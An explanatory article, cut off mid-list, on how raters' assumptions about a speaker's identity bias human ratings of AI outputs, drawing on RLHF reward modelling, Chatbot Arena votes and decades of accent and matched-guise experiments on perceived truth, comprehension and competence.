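# How evaluators' expectations about a speaker's identity distort human ratings of AI outputs

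## How a guess about the speaker enters a rating

People who rate an AI system's answers also form an impression of who or what is answering. Fluent or hesitant wording can make the writer seem like an expert or a beginner, and a note that a machine wrote the text can change how a reader takes all of it. An identity effect is the change in a rating that such an impression causes when the content stays the same. Researchers studied these effects in human speech, with accents and dialects, long before chatbots existed. They matter for AI because developers rely on human feedback, meaning people's ratings and choices, to compare and train models.

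### From a rating to a trained model

The simplest rating is a score for a single answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Many chat products offer only a thumbs up or down.

More often the rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The best-known public example is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can test models for free. A visitor writes a prompt, sees the answers of "Model A" and "Model B" side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

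Error marking is slower and more specific. According to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), the standard method for evaluating translations has professional translators mark each error in the text and note its type and severity. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used a lighter version in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). One group of raters said whether each answer contained each of ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality.

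Having raters mark specific errors only partly keeps their general impressions out of the ratings. When the researchers included answers written for a different question, raters reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Raters agreed least on factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most on refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

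Votes become a leaderboard through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model one number. If A has the number a and B has the number b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The formula predicts votes using only the difference between the two models' ratings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the formula fits least well when the models are closely related. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. The paper's explanation is that voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

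Training uses the same formula. Developers collect pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. They fit it by minimizing −log P(chosen beats rejected) across all the pairs, with r in place of a and b. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's training data doesn't include the rater's reason for a choice. Some rating screens offer eight degrees of preference, but as Lambert notes, developers reduce these to a choice of one answer over the other before training.

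An identity effect gets into a model through that loss. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters pick the more confident one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model scores the confident answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A difference in quality that won 60% of the votes would produce the same gap. The chat model then earns reward for sounding sure of itself.

Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily into the final model, and that developers wouldn't think to address many of them in the raters' instructions. AI models now do much of this rating, but his September 2026 revision still describes human preference data as a competitive advantage that the leading laboratories guard.

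### Cues and labels

A rater can learn about the speaker from an identity label or an identity cue. A label is a statement outside the answer about who produced it, such as "written by a human" or a model's name. A cue is a feature of the answer itself, which can be an accent, a dialect, a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly", or a persona. A persona is the character a model presents through its name, manner or claimed expertise.

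Blinding, or hiding information about the source from the rater, works on labels. Arena reveals the two models' names only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, mentions that Arena also discards votes in which a model revealed its own name. Cues in the text remain, since removing them would mean rewriting the answer the rater is supposed to judge.

The text of an AI's answer can reveal which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, labeled by model. It identified the source of new, unlabeled answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated the texts. In a test with four smaller models, telling them to write plain text without lists or bold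 type reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Some people are very good at a coarser version of what a classifier does with thousands of training examples. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust ...*, hired readers to sort 300 English articles into human-written and AI-generated. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong on one article.

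Those readers were trying to identify the source, but a rater judging helpfulness may never think about it. So these two studies show only that the information is available. Testing whether raters use it, and whether it changes their scores, requires a different kind of experiment.

Cues in an answer's text and labels attached to it can also affect training differently. A reward model's input is only the prompt and the answer, so the model being trained can copy a cue such as a confident tone, but not a label such as a prestigious company's name. If raters favor answers shown under that name, the label distorts the leaderboard directly. It can also distort training indirectly if the favored company's answers share a stylistic habit and the reward model learns to reward that habit.

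### The parts of a rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = quality + identity effect + rater severity + noise

Quality is the score the answer deserves on the criterion, whoever the speaker is. The identity effect is the number of points the rater adds or subtracts because of a belief about the speaker. Rater severity is how harshly or leniently the rater scores every answer, and it is negative for a harsh rater. Noise is everything else, including differences in how the same rater would score the same answer on another day.

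Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply to AI outputs a statistical method that researchers in educational testing have used for decades to grade essays fairly. In this method, the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than k − 1 equal the quality of the output minus the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the rater, and a threshold for that step of the scale. They fitted it to scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the models, but after the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the summaries written by people. They call this a proof of concept, and many of the summaries had scores from only one rater. Still, the ranking changed after they accounted for who did the rating, so the raw averages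 did not reflect the models alone.

Severity is the easier problem, because comparisons mostly remove it. The same person judges both answers, so a harsh streak applies to both and drops out of the difference:

preference for A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (identity effect on A − identity effect on B) + noise

Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period, but their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. Individual voters also chose that option more often over time, so people were getting harder to please. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

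The identity effect cancels out of a comparison only when both answers give the same impression of the speaker. If one hedges and the other does not, the effect remains in the difference between their ratings. Hiring more raters does not remove it either. Random noise averages out, and differences in severity even out if the same mix of raters judges every model, but a belief that most raters share still skews the result, however many ratings are collected.

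*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) comes closest to estimating a separate term for identity. It adds a term to the same kind of equation for each combination of rater and identity group, a technique that education researchers use to check whether examiners favor some groups of students. The raters were nine AI models scoring social media comments for hatefulness, and the groups were the people whom the comments attacked, not the people who wrote them. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. For example, all nine models found hatefulness more readily in comments aimed at Muslims than the rest of their scoring would predict.

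The method can't detect a bias that the human raters share. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's true score from human ratings, so their extra term measures how far an AI rater departs from people, and a shared human bias would be included in the "true" score. A similar problem arises when every answer in a dataset comes from a machine and the raters know it, because the ratings can't then distinguish a rater who dislikes machine writing from one who is severe.

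To hold quality fixed and change only the apparent speaker, researchers can run a matched-guise experiment, in which they present one speaker or text under different identities and compare the ratings. If a label signals the identity, the text can stay exactly the same. Cues in the wording are harder to test because changing them can also change the content. "The bridge is possibly unsafe" makes a different claim from "the bridge is unsafe", so a rater who scores the two differently may be responding to the claim. So when Hosking and colleagues made answers sound more or less assertive, they also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves.

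### When the source is fair evidence

It can be reasonable to consider who is speaking. Someone who asks a question about tax law and cannot check the answer does well to consider how often that source has been right before. Other cues about the speaker are useful only if they track that record. In people, a command of technical language usually takes years to acquire, so it is some evidence of expertise. A chatbot can adopt an expert's manner after one line of instruction, so its manner is a much weaker guide.

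A rater's job is different because the developer who pays for the rating wants to learn about this particular answer. A rater who relies on the source reports a prior belief as if it were a finding about the answer.

In an invented example, a rater is given two identical answers, one from an "expert" and one from a "novice". Before reading them, the rater gives the expert's answer an 80% chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1) and the novice's a 50% chance (1 to 1). If the rater reads quickly and finds mild support for the answer, the odds double to 8 to 1 and 2 to 1. A proper check instead would multiply or divide the odds by 50.

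| What the rater does | "Expert" | "Novice" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Quick reading, mild support | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| Proper check, answer holds up | 99.5% | 98% | 1.5 |
| Proper check, answer fails | 7% | 2% | 5 |

The rater has reasoned correctly in every row. After a quick reading, though, the "expert" score still mostly reflects the rater's starting belief, and identical answers end up 22 points apart. Better checking shrinks this gap because strong evidence pushes both scores toward the same end of the scale, but the difference in starting beliefs remains, and it keeps the expert's odds at four times the novice's in all four rows. The plain sum above is therefore a simplification, since the identity effect depends on how well the rater can check the answer. The effect should be largest on hard questions, under time pressure, and among raters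 who lack the expertise to verify an answer.

The harm grows when the developer holds the same belief. Suppose the developer also starts at 4 to 1 for the "expert" and treats the rater's 8 to 1 as fresh evidence. Multiplying the two counts the expert's reputation twice and gives 32 to 1, or 97%, when everything anyone knows supports 89%.

Forensic scientists know this as the criminalist's paradox. A fingerprint examiner who takes the DNA result into account may reach the right conclusion more often, but the court already has that result and wants an independent opinion on the prints. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue that the case refutes the seemingly obvious principle that one should use all relevant information when drawing an inference.

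A rater who ignores an informative cue will misjudge more individual answers, which is reason enough for a user to rely on the cue. But developers run evaluations largely to catch the cases where expectation fails, such as a model that has become accurate but still sounds hesitant, or one that still sounds polished but has started making things up. Ratings based on manner will be slowest to reflect these changes. Manner is part of the quality being rated only when the evaluation is testing it, as when developers want to know whether a tutoring program sounds patient.

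The rater in the illustration reasoned from a record, but real raters may be less methodical. Researchers have proposed three other ways a speaker's apparent identity could affect a score. The first is stereotyping, in which the rater associates a way of speaking, or a named group, with intelligence or honesty and judges the content to match. The second is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a message. People may mistake a message that is hard to follow for one that is less true. Third, a rater may guess what the experimenter wants to find and give ratings that support it. A label alone can trigger the stereotype or the guess, but it doesn't change the words or the sound, so an experiment that changes only the supposed speaker can separate the effect of stereotyping from that of fluency.

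## Speech experiments that change only the supposed speaker

Matched-guise experiments began in Montreal in 1960, when the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues wanted to measure how English- and French-speaking Canadians reacted to each other's speech without asking them outright. In their design, listeners heard the same person speak both languages. Later researchers instead kept the recording the same and changed only who seemed to be talking.

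### The matched guise

The Montreal researchers recorded four bilingual men reading a passage of French philosophical prose and then a fluent English translation of it. Two other men each read it in one language, as filler. Listeners heard all ten recordings, each about two and a half minutes long. French and English alternated, and each bilingual's two readings were as far apart as possible. The researchers told listeners to expect ten male voices and did not mention that some of the men would speak twice.

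The listeners rated each voice on traits such as intelligence, kindness and height. English-speaking listeners tended to rate the same man more favorably when he spoke English than when he spoke French, and French-speaking listeners did too on many traits. Because the man and the message were the same, the researchers attributed the difference to attitudes toward the two languages and the people who speak them.

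*Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal* (Laur, 2016) reports a new version of the experiment from 2004, with a representative sample of the city's population. Laur tested how far a listener's own language group accounts for the ratings and concluded that some earlier interpretations need adjusting.

Agheyisi and Fishman objected in 1970 that the method treats each population as having a single way of speaking, when bilingual communities often switch between languages. Listeners therefore might not take a recording in French to represent "a French Canadian."

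Another objection is that the Montreal researchers never explained why listeners had to be unaware that voices repeated, and gave no direct evidence that they were unaware. In *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, Soukup told 123 students in Vienna that they would hear each speaker twice. Three Austrians had each recorded a one-minute argument about genetically engineered food, once in standard German and once in Upper Austrian dialect, and the students rated every recording on 22 five-point scales.

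Knowing that two recordings came from the same person did not stop the students from rating them differently. All three speakers sounded more educated in the standard language, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and also more arrogant. In dialect they sounded more honest, more relaxed and coarser. But Soukup had asked how the speakers would come across to a public audience, and a student could answer that from knowledge of the common stereotypes without sharing them.

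Soukup's data also show that a guise changes more than the language variety. Listeners rated one of the two women much less likeable in the standard language than in dialect (2.5 against 3.6), while the other two speakers' ratings did not differ significantly. Across the 22 scales, the ratings of the other two speakers' standard readings correlated at 0.92, but hers correlated at only 0.56 with one of them and not significantly with the other. Something in how she read, perhaps her pitch or tone of voice, affected the scores. In an experiment with only three or four speakers, the effect of one awkward reading can be mistaken for listeners' attitude to a language.

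The method also can't separate the effects of stereotyping from those of processing fluency, because a dialect both brings a social group to mind and makes speech harder for some listeners to follow.

### One voice, two faces

These experiments keep the recording the same and change only who listeners believe is speaking. *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping* (Kang and Rubin, 2009) named the effect. In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, listeners judge a person by the way they speak, whereas in reverse linguistic stereotyping, listeners' beliefs about the speaker's group change how they judge the speech, whatever it sounds like.

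The research grew out of complaints about foreign teaching assistants at American universities. For *Effects of accent, ethnicity, and lecture topic on undergraduates' perceptions*, Rubin and Smith (1990) played lectures by instructors with Chinese accents to 92 undergraduates. The actual strength of the accent had few direct effects on what the students understood or what they thought of the teacher. The instructor's apparent ethnicity and the lecture topic mattered more. Students who thought the accent was strong, rightly or wrongly, judged the speaker a poor teacher.

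In the best-known experiment, reported in 1992 in *Nonlanguage factors affecting undergraduates' judgments*, Rubin played undergraduates a short lecture recorded by a native speaker of American English while they looked at a photograph of the supposed instructor. Some saw an Asian face and others a dark-haired white face of similar attractiveness. Those who saw the Asian face reported more of a foreign accent, though the recording had none, and did worse on a test of the lecture's content. Kang and Rubin report that comprehension usually falls by about 12% in this line of research.

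These experiments compare group averages, but Kang and Rubin wanted to know which listeners are prone to the effect, so they had each person judge the same voice under both identities. Their 158 listeners, 102 of them native speakers of English, heard two four-minute parts of a lecture about galaxies. The speaker in both was a man from a small town in Michigan whose colleagues considered him especially clear. A photograph and a made-up biography presented him as a Chinese teaching assistant for one part and as a white American for the other. Between the two parts, listeners heard a different person with a real East Asian accent, to make them less likely to notice the repeated voice.

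Each listener then received two scores:

tendency = rating of the "American" speaker − rating of the "Chinese" speaker

One score used ratings of superiority and the other used ratings of social attractiveness, such as friendliness. Before subtracting, the researchers adjusted the ratings for how good-looking the listener found each man. They then checked whether the two scores predicted how well the listener had understood the "Chinese" lecturer, how good a teacher he seemed and how foreign he sounded. The comprehension test was a transcript with 52 missing words to fill in.

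Listeners who rated the "Chinese" speaker lower on superiority tended to hear a stronger accent, and those who rated him lower on social attractiveness tended to fill in fewer of the missing words. Lower scores on either trait also predicted lower ratings of his teaching. Neither trait score predicted any of these results for the "American" speaker.

According to the paper, the two scores together explain about a tenth of the variation between listeners on each outcome, or 6% to 8% after the standard adjustment for the number of predictors. The test statistics printed with these figures should match them, but they imply only about 4% to 5%. So the tendency explains a small part of how listeners differ, though exactly how much is uncertain.

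The design is also somewhat circular, because the tendency score contains the listener's ratings of the "Chinese" speaker, and the researchers used it to predict other judgments of that speaker from the same session. Someone who found that part of the lecture dull might have rated him lower on everything. This is less of a problem for the comprehension result, because filling in missing words isn't an opinion, but a listener who got lost may have liked the speaker less as a result. Kang and Rubin proposed using the procedure to screen examiners and job interviewers, but acknowledged that they had not tested whether a person would get the same score on another day.

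### What listeners hear and what they report

A photograph of the supposed speaker could raise an accent rating in two ways. It might change how the voice sounds to the listener, who then hears an accent. Or the listener might hear the same thing whichever face is shown, but rate it differently. The second effect should be easier to correct, because the listener still has an accurate impression of the speech.

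Zheng and Samuel (2017) ran six experiments at Stony Brook University to find out which of these happens. They recorded a native speaker of American English and a Mandarin speaker with a strong Chinese accent saying "cancer", "theater" and "thousand". Software blended the two recordings of each word into eight steps, from strongly accented to native, with pitch and length matched. Most of the tests used the four middle steps, which were ambiguous, so a face should have shifted their ratings most easily. Students rated each word from 1 (native) to 4 (accented). The first four experiments each used data from 24 students. All were native English speakers, and none were East Asian.

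The first experiment used still photographs, as Rubin had. Half the students saw an Asian woman's face throughout the first block of trials, and the other half saw a white woman's. Those who saw the Asian face rated the words as more accented, and the face accounted for 31% of the variation between listeners. After a short break everyone saw the other face, and this time those who saw the white face rated the words as more accented. The effect was about as large (29%).

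The twelve students who began with the Asian face gave higher accent ratings overall than the twelve who began with the other face, averaging 2.52 against 2.15. But on average, the students rated the words almost identically with either face. If the Asian face had made the words sound more accented, the same student should have rated them higher with that face than with the other.

Zheng and Samuel suggest that students first gave the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, then overcompensated when the other face appeared. A photograph shown during a recording has no obvious purpose, so people look for one. When asked afterwards, 19 of the 24 students correctly guessed that the study was about faces and accent ratings. But the ratings would look much the same if each student had set a standard in the first block and kept to it. One group may also have had harsher raters by chance,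 which can easily happen with twelve people in each.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the photographs with video and dubbed the words onto moving lips, so students had an ordinary reason to see a face. The reversal disappeared, and so did most of the effect. Overall, students rated the words slightly more accented with the Asian face, at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050), but the difference was not significant in either block alone.

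The third experiment kept the videos, but the Asian woman now also appeared to say the most strongly accented version of each word, and the white woman the most native version. This reversed the effect, because a slight accent seemed weaker next to a strong one. Students rated the ambiguous words as less accented with the Asian face (2.42) than with the white face (2.63), and the gap was much wider in the first block (2.21 against 2.83).

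In the first three experiments, each face had its own block of trials. In the fourth, Zheng and Samuel used the same videos as in the third but mixed the two faces from trial to trial. The face then had no significant effect overall, though a difference of 0.09 points remained on one of the four ambiguous steps. People who design rating tasks can mix their trials in the same way.

All four experiments used the same ambiguous recordings, yet the apparent effect of the face shrank, vanished or reversed depending on how the researchers arranged the trials. It is hard to see how the face could change the sound itself so variably. Vaughn and Baese-Berk similarly note in *Effects of Talker Order on Accent Ratings* that researchers often treat an accent rating as a fixed property of the talker, though the order of the tasks, among other things, can influence it.

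In the last two experiments, Zheng and Samuel tried to measure hearing more directly, using an effect called selective adaptation. After someone hears one sound many times in a row, similar sounds seem less like it. They first confirmed that this happens with accents. In that experiment, 48 listeners heard one version of a word 30 times, rated all eight versions, and then repeated the cycle many times. Their ratings of the ambiguous versions fell by 0.27 points after they heard the strongly accented version and rose by 0.47 after they heard the native one.

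Another 48 people then did the same with video. This time the repeated word was always the most ambiguous version, dubbed onto the Asian face on one day and the white face on another. If the Asian face made that word sound accented, hearing it 30 times should have had the same effect as hearing a real accent. The repetition had no detectable effect with either face.

A sound that exists only in the listener's mind can cause adaptation. In earlier work, Samuel replaced the "b" in words like "alphabet" with noise. People still heard a "b", and after many repetitions they became less likely to report that sound elsewhere, just as if it had been there. So if the face had made people hear an accent, the test had some chance of detecting it.

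But this is weaker evidence than the first four experiments. As Zheng and Samuel acknowledge, context from words has generally produced adaptation in past studies, while visual context has not, even when lip movements changed the consonant people said they heard. The test therefore can't rule out a visual effect here. The effect of the face on ratings was also already small with video, so any matching change in hearing might have been too slight to detect among 48 people.

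Even so, the six experiments together make judgment the better explanation for the accent ratings. They don't explain the drop in comprehension that Rubin found, because their participants didn't have to understand anything longer than a single word.

### When a face lowers comprehension

*Does race impact speech perception?* (Kutlu, Tiv and colleagues, 2022) measured accent ratings and comprehension among 25 students in Gainesville, Florida, and 25 in Montreal. The students heard 120 short sentences in American, British and Indian English, with background noise. A photograph of a white or South Asian woman appeared a quarter of a second before each sentence and stayed on the screen while the students typed what they had heard. They then heard half of the sentences again and rated the accent from 1 (none) to 9 (heavy). Every student heard all three varieties with both kinds of face, so differences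 in how harshly individual students rate cancel out.

| City and variety | Accent rating, white face | Accent rating, South Asian face | Words correct, white face | Words correct, South Asian face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville, American | 2.0 | 3.5 | 98% | 97% |
| Gainesville, British | 4.8 | 5.6 | 98% | 93% |
| Gainesville, Indian | 7.2 | 7.5 | 96% | 83% |
| Montreal, American | 2.4 | 2.2 | 98% | 98% |
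| Montreal, British | 6.4 | 6.5 | 98% | 98% |
| Montreal, Indian | 7.8 | 7.6 | 98% | 97% |

In Gainesville, students rated American English a point and a half more accented when they saw the South Asian face, but they typed almost as many of its words correctly. This fits Zheng and Samuel's account well, since the students reported a stronger accent in speech they had understood. Indian English showed the opposite pattern, as the South Asian face hardly changed its accent rating but students typed 13 percentage points fewer words correctly.

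That loss is hard to explain as a change in reporting. A student who has guessed the purpose of the experiment can easily change an accent rating, but would have to get words wrong on purpose to lower a transcription score. Reduced effort is more plausible. Someone who expects not to understand a speaker may listen less closely or give up sooner on a difficult word, which would reduce comprehension most when the speech is already hard to follow. In that case, the face changes how much people take in without changing how the voice sounds to them. Paying students for every correct word would help test this, because the extra effort should shrink the gap.

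In Montreal, the faces didn't reliably change either measure. Kutlu and colleagues connect this to daily life in a city where people constantly move between languages and bilingualism has public support. The Montreal students did use their languages more evenly day to day than the Gainesville students, who were also somewhat bilingual but mostly used English. But the two cities differ in many other ways, and 25 students from one university can't represent either of them. The comparison shows that the effect isn't universal, but it doesn't establish why.

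Listeners' expectations could also explain the comprehension results without any prejudice. Listeners use what they know about a speaker to predict the sounds that are coming, and a wrong prediction makes speech harder to follow. On this view, an Asian face hurts comprehension of a native speaker because listeners expect an accent that the speaker doesn't have. The same face should then help when the speaker does have the accent. In 2015, McGowan found that listeners understood Chinese-accented English better with an Asian face on the screen. Babel and Russell's finding from the same year, that an Asian face made Canadian English harder to understand, is also consistent with this explanation.

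The Gainesville results go against this account. The South Asian face matched only one variety, Indian English, yet that variety had the largest loss. American English, for which the face was most misleading, lost almost nothing. Perhaps a face helps only listeners who know the accent it brings to mind. The Florida students who had checked the recordings beforehand had little experience of Indian English. If the students in the main experiment were similar, seeing a South Asian face may have led them to expect difficulty without knowing which sounds to expect. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared listeners who knew the accent with listeners who didn't.

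Experiments that pair each face with its own voice can't isolate the effect of listeners' expectations about the speaker. In 2013, Yi and colleagues showed listeners videos of Korean and white speakers. Compared with sound alone, video raised accent ratings for the Korean speakers and lowered them for the white speakers. It also improved comprehension more for the white speakers than for the Korean speakers. But the clips of the two groups differed in sound and lip movements as well as in the speakers' faces, so any of these could have contributed to the results.

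All of these studies used human voices, so applying them to AI outputs is an inference. The findings about judgment carry over most easily, because a rater who reads an answer also has to turn an impression into a number. The loss of comprehension should matter less for text, since a reader can reread a sentence. It could still affect people who rate a voice assistant and hear each reply only once. If they miss words because of who they think is speaking, they can't recover those words by choosing a score more carefully.

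## What accents do to judgments of truth and competence

Raters of AI outputs more often judge whether an answer is true, or how capable its author seems, than judge an accent or transcribe a sentence. Researchers have tested how spoken accents affect both judgments. The effect on judgments of truth is small, and most later studies have not found it. The effect on judgments of competence is larger and appears across dozens of studies of job interviews.

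Because an accent can affect a rating through either stereotyping or processing fluency, these experiments need a way to tell the two apart.

### Trivia read aloud

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) proposed in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* that listeners doubt foreign-accented speech partly because it is harder to process. In earlier research, people were more inclined to believe "Osorno is in Chile" when the color of the type made it easier to read. Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth has some basis, since people repeat true statements more often than false ones, and repetition makes a sentence easier to process.

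To test this with speech, the researchers had to account for the possibility that listeners think foreigners know less, so they made the speakers messengers. Each listener first recorded five trivia statements that the experimenter had written, supposedly for future participants, and learned only afterwards which ones were true. The experimenter then explained that the voices they were about to hear belonged to people who had done the same. A speaker's background therefore had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

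Nine people recorded 45 statements such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can." Three were native speakers of English, three had a mild foreign accent, and three had a heavy one. The non-native speakers' first languages were Polish, Turkish, German, Korean and Italian. Twenty-eight native speakers of American English heard 15 statements from each group and rated each statement by marking a 14-centimeter line from "definitely false" to "definitely true." The average mark was at 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. Ratings for both foreign accents were significantly lower than for native speakers, but did not differ significantly from each other.

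The gap is about 5% of the line's length. The midpoint is 7 cm, so listeners on average leaned slightly toward believing the native speakers and were close to neutral about the others.

The messenger procedure gave listeners a good reason to ignore the speaker's background, but an accent could still bring a stereotype to mind. Also, if the fluency explanation is right, listeners should believe a heavy accent less than a mild one, but they believed it only slightly less. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggest that listeners may have noticed the heavy accents and tried to correct for them, but didn't correct enough.

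Their second experiment tested whether people can make that correction. They told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether difficulty in understanding speech affects belief. The listeners heard one speaker at a time and then rated how hard that speaker was to follow. The penalty for a mild accent disappeared (7.52 cm, against 7.47 for native speakers), but statements in a heavy accent still averaged only 6.9. Listeners also tended to believe speakers less when they found them harder to understand, as the fluency explanation predicts.

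The second experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether a warning corrects a mild bias but fails against a strong one. Besides warning participants, Lev-Ari and Keysar grouped the statements by speaker and added the difficulty ratings. Any of these three changes could have removed the penalty, as could chance in a sample this small. They say themselves that the two experiments can't be compared directly.

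### Attempts to repeat the result

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, first tried to extend the finding to background noise. If the effort of understanding an accent lowers belief, noise should lower it too. They mixed trivia statements with white noise for 26 students, with the babble of other voices for 12, and with louder babble for 13 more. Separate groups confirmed that the white noise and the louder babble made the statements harder to understand, but none of the noise changed the truth ratings.

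The noise experiments were small, and they may not be a fair test of the fluency account. According to that account, when people don't notice why a statement is hard to process, they take the difficulty as a sign that it is false. But someone listening through loud static knows why the sentence is hard to hear.

Souza and Markman then tested accents with 65 students, more than twice as many as in the original experiment. The students heard 16 statements from a native English speaker, 16 from Brazilians and 16 from Koreans. Their ratings of the statements' truth did not differ significantly between the three accents (p = 0.83). The researchers had checked that the foreign voices sounded accented, but not that they were hard to understand. Also, one woman read all the native statements they analyzed. If she sounded unconvincing, that could have lowered the ratings of those statements and hidden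 a small effect of accent.

The paper's last study did check how hard the speakers were to understand. Sixty students read a product's specifications, listened to a customer's review and estimated the price. Other listeners had rated the foreign reviewers as harder to understand (3.54 against 1.05 on a seven-point scale). Positive reviews raised the estimates considerably, so the students were listening, but the reviewer's accent made no difference.

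Other researchers also found that accents did not make statements less believable. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes an experiment that Stocker ran in Switzerland in 2017 with Italian, English, French and Swiss-German accents. Neither French-speaking nor Swiss-German listeners believed accented statements less. *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) adds that Stocker's listeners did show stereotypes about the credibility of foreign speakers in a separate task. It also lists a 2021 study by Wetzel and Gygax among those that found no loss of belief.

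Lorenzoni and colleagues' own experiment used the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before. Sixty Italians heard 40 obscure statements and said whether each was interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they heard the same 40 mixed with 40 new ones and rated the truth of each from 1 to 6. Some participants heard only native speakers, and the rest heard only foreign speakers, from 16 countries. If a foreign accent makes speech harder to take in, it should lower belief in the new statements and weaken the boost from repetition.

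Accent made little difference to belief in new statements, which averaged 3.58 in native voices and 3.50 in foreign ones. Repetition raised belief by about 0.6 points in both groups. A separate group of listeners had rated the foreign voices lower on eight of eleven traits, including competence and honesty. These ratings didn't help predict which statements people believed, so listeners can think less of a speaker and still believe what the speaker says.

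The participants who judged the truth of the statements did not find the foreign speakers significantly harder to understand, which weakens the test of fluency. They also heard only one kind of voice, so they may have had no contrast to react to. In an earlier study, Lorenzoni and others attributed written statements to a native or a foreign-accented speaker, and readers believed the foreign-accented speaker's statements more. Perhaps people credit foreigners with knowing different things, and this offsets some of the credibility lost when speech is harder to understand. That could explain the mixed results, but showing it would require measuring both effects in one experiment.

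The best evidence for the fluency explanation came from Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari in 2021. They reasoned that if the effort of understanding an accent causes disbelief, getting used to the accent should reduce that disbelief. Their 220 British listeners heard eight short stories read by either Polish or British speakers, then rated the truth of trivia statements in both accents on a scale from 0 to 100. Listeners who had heard the British stories believed the British speakers more than the Polish ones (60 against 38). Those who had heard the Polish stories showed a smaller gap (58 against 44) and could also transcribe more Polish-accented speech.

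Barlow and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and repeated this experiment with the same recordings and 216 listeners. All four average ratings fell between 53 and 55. The Polish stories didn't improve transcription either, as both groups correctly transcribed about 50 of the 60 scored words. Listeners with more explicit prejudice against Polish migrants tended to give all statements lower ratings, whatever the accent.

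Barlow and colleagues argue that their result is still consistent with the fluency explanation, because the stories should change belief only if they make the speech easier to understand. In the original experiment, listeners without practice managed only 36 words. The new participants may already have been used to varied accents. But the transcription test contained only Polish-accented sentences, so it can't show that listeners found Polish accents as easy to follow as British ones.

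The table puts the studies that reported averages on one scale, where 0 is "definitely false" and 100 is "definitely true."

| Study | Listeners | Native accent | Foreign accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, no warning | 28 | 54 | 50 (mild), 49 (heavy) |
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, with warning | 27 | 53 | 54 (mild), 49 (heavy) |
| Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, British stories first | 220 in both groups | 60 | 38 |
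| Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, Polish stories first | (as above) | 58 | 44 |
| Barlow and colleagues, both groups | 216 | 53–55 | 53–55 |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues, new statements | 60 in both groups | 52 | 50 |

The 22-point gap looks like the outlier. It is more than four times as large as the 5-point gap in 2010, and it disappeared when other researchers used the same recordings. The 5-point gap is harder to dismiss. Barlow and colleagues estimated a difference of less than one point between the accents, but their margin of error is about five points either way, and the margin in the Italian experiment is about as wide. A 5-point gap is therefore close to the largest that would be consistent with either study's data.

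An accent may lower listeners' belief in a statement by a few points in some conditions, but nobody has established which conditions, or whether the effort of understanding the accent is the cause. The finding that warned listeners can correct for a mild accent has even less support, because it depends on an effect that other researchers have had trouble finding.

### Job interviews in five accents

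Listeners in the trivia experiments judged a sentence that the speaker had not written. Interviewers also assess the speaker, so a stereotype about the speaker can affect their scores more directly.

Levon, Sharma and colleagues (2020) tested this with applicants for a job in a law firm in *Accent Bias in Britain*, a project at Queen Mary University of London and the University of York. They first asked 827 people to rate the names of 38 accents for prestige and pleasantness. The ranking had barely changed since a survey in 1970. Standard and middle-class accents ranked near the top for prestige, and accents associated with industrial cities and ethnic minorities ranked near the bottom.

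The researchers then played recorded voices to 1,062 members of the public, chosen to represent the population of the United Kingdom. Ten young men recorded scripted interview answers, two in each of five accents:

- Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent, sometimes called "BBC English"
- General Northern English, a middle-class accent
- Urban West Yorkshire English, a working-class accent
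- Estuary English, a working-class accent of the southeast
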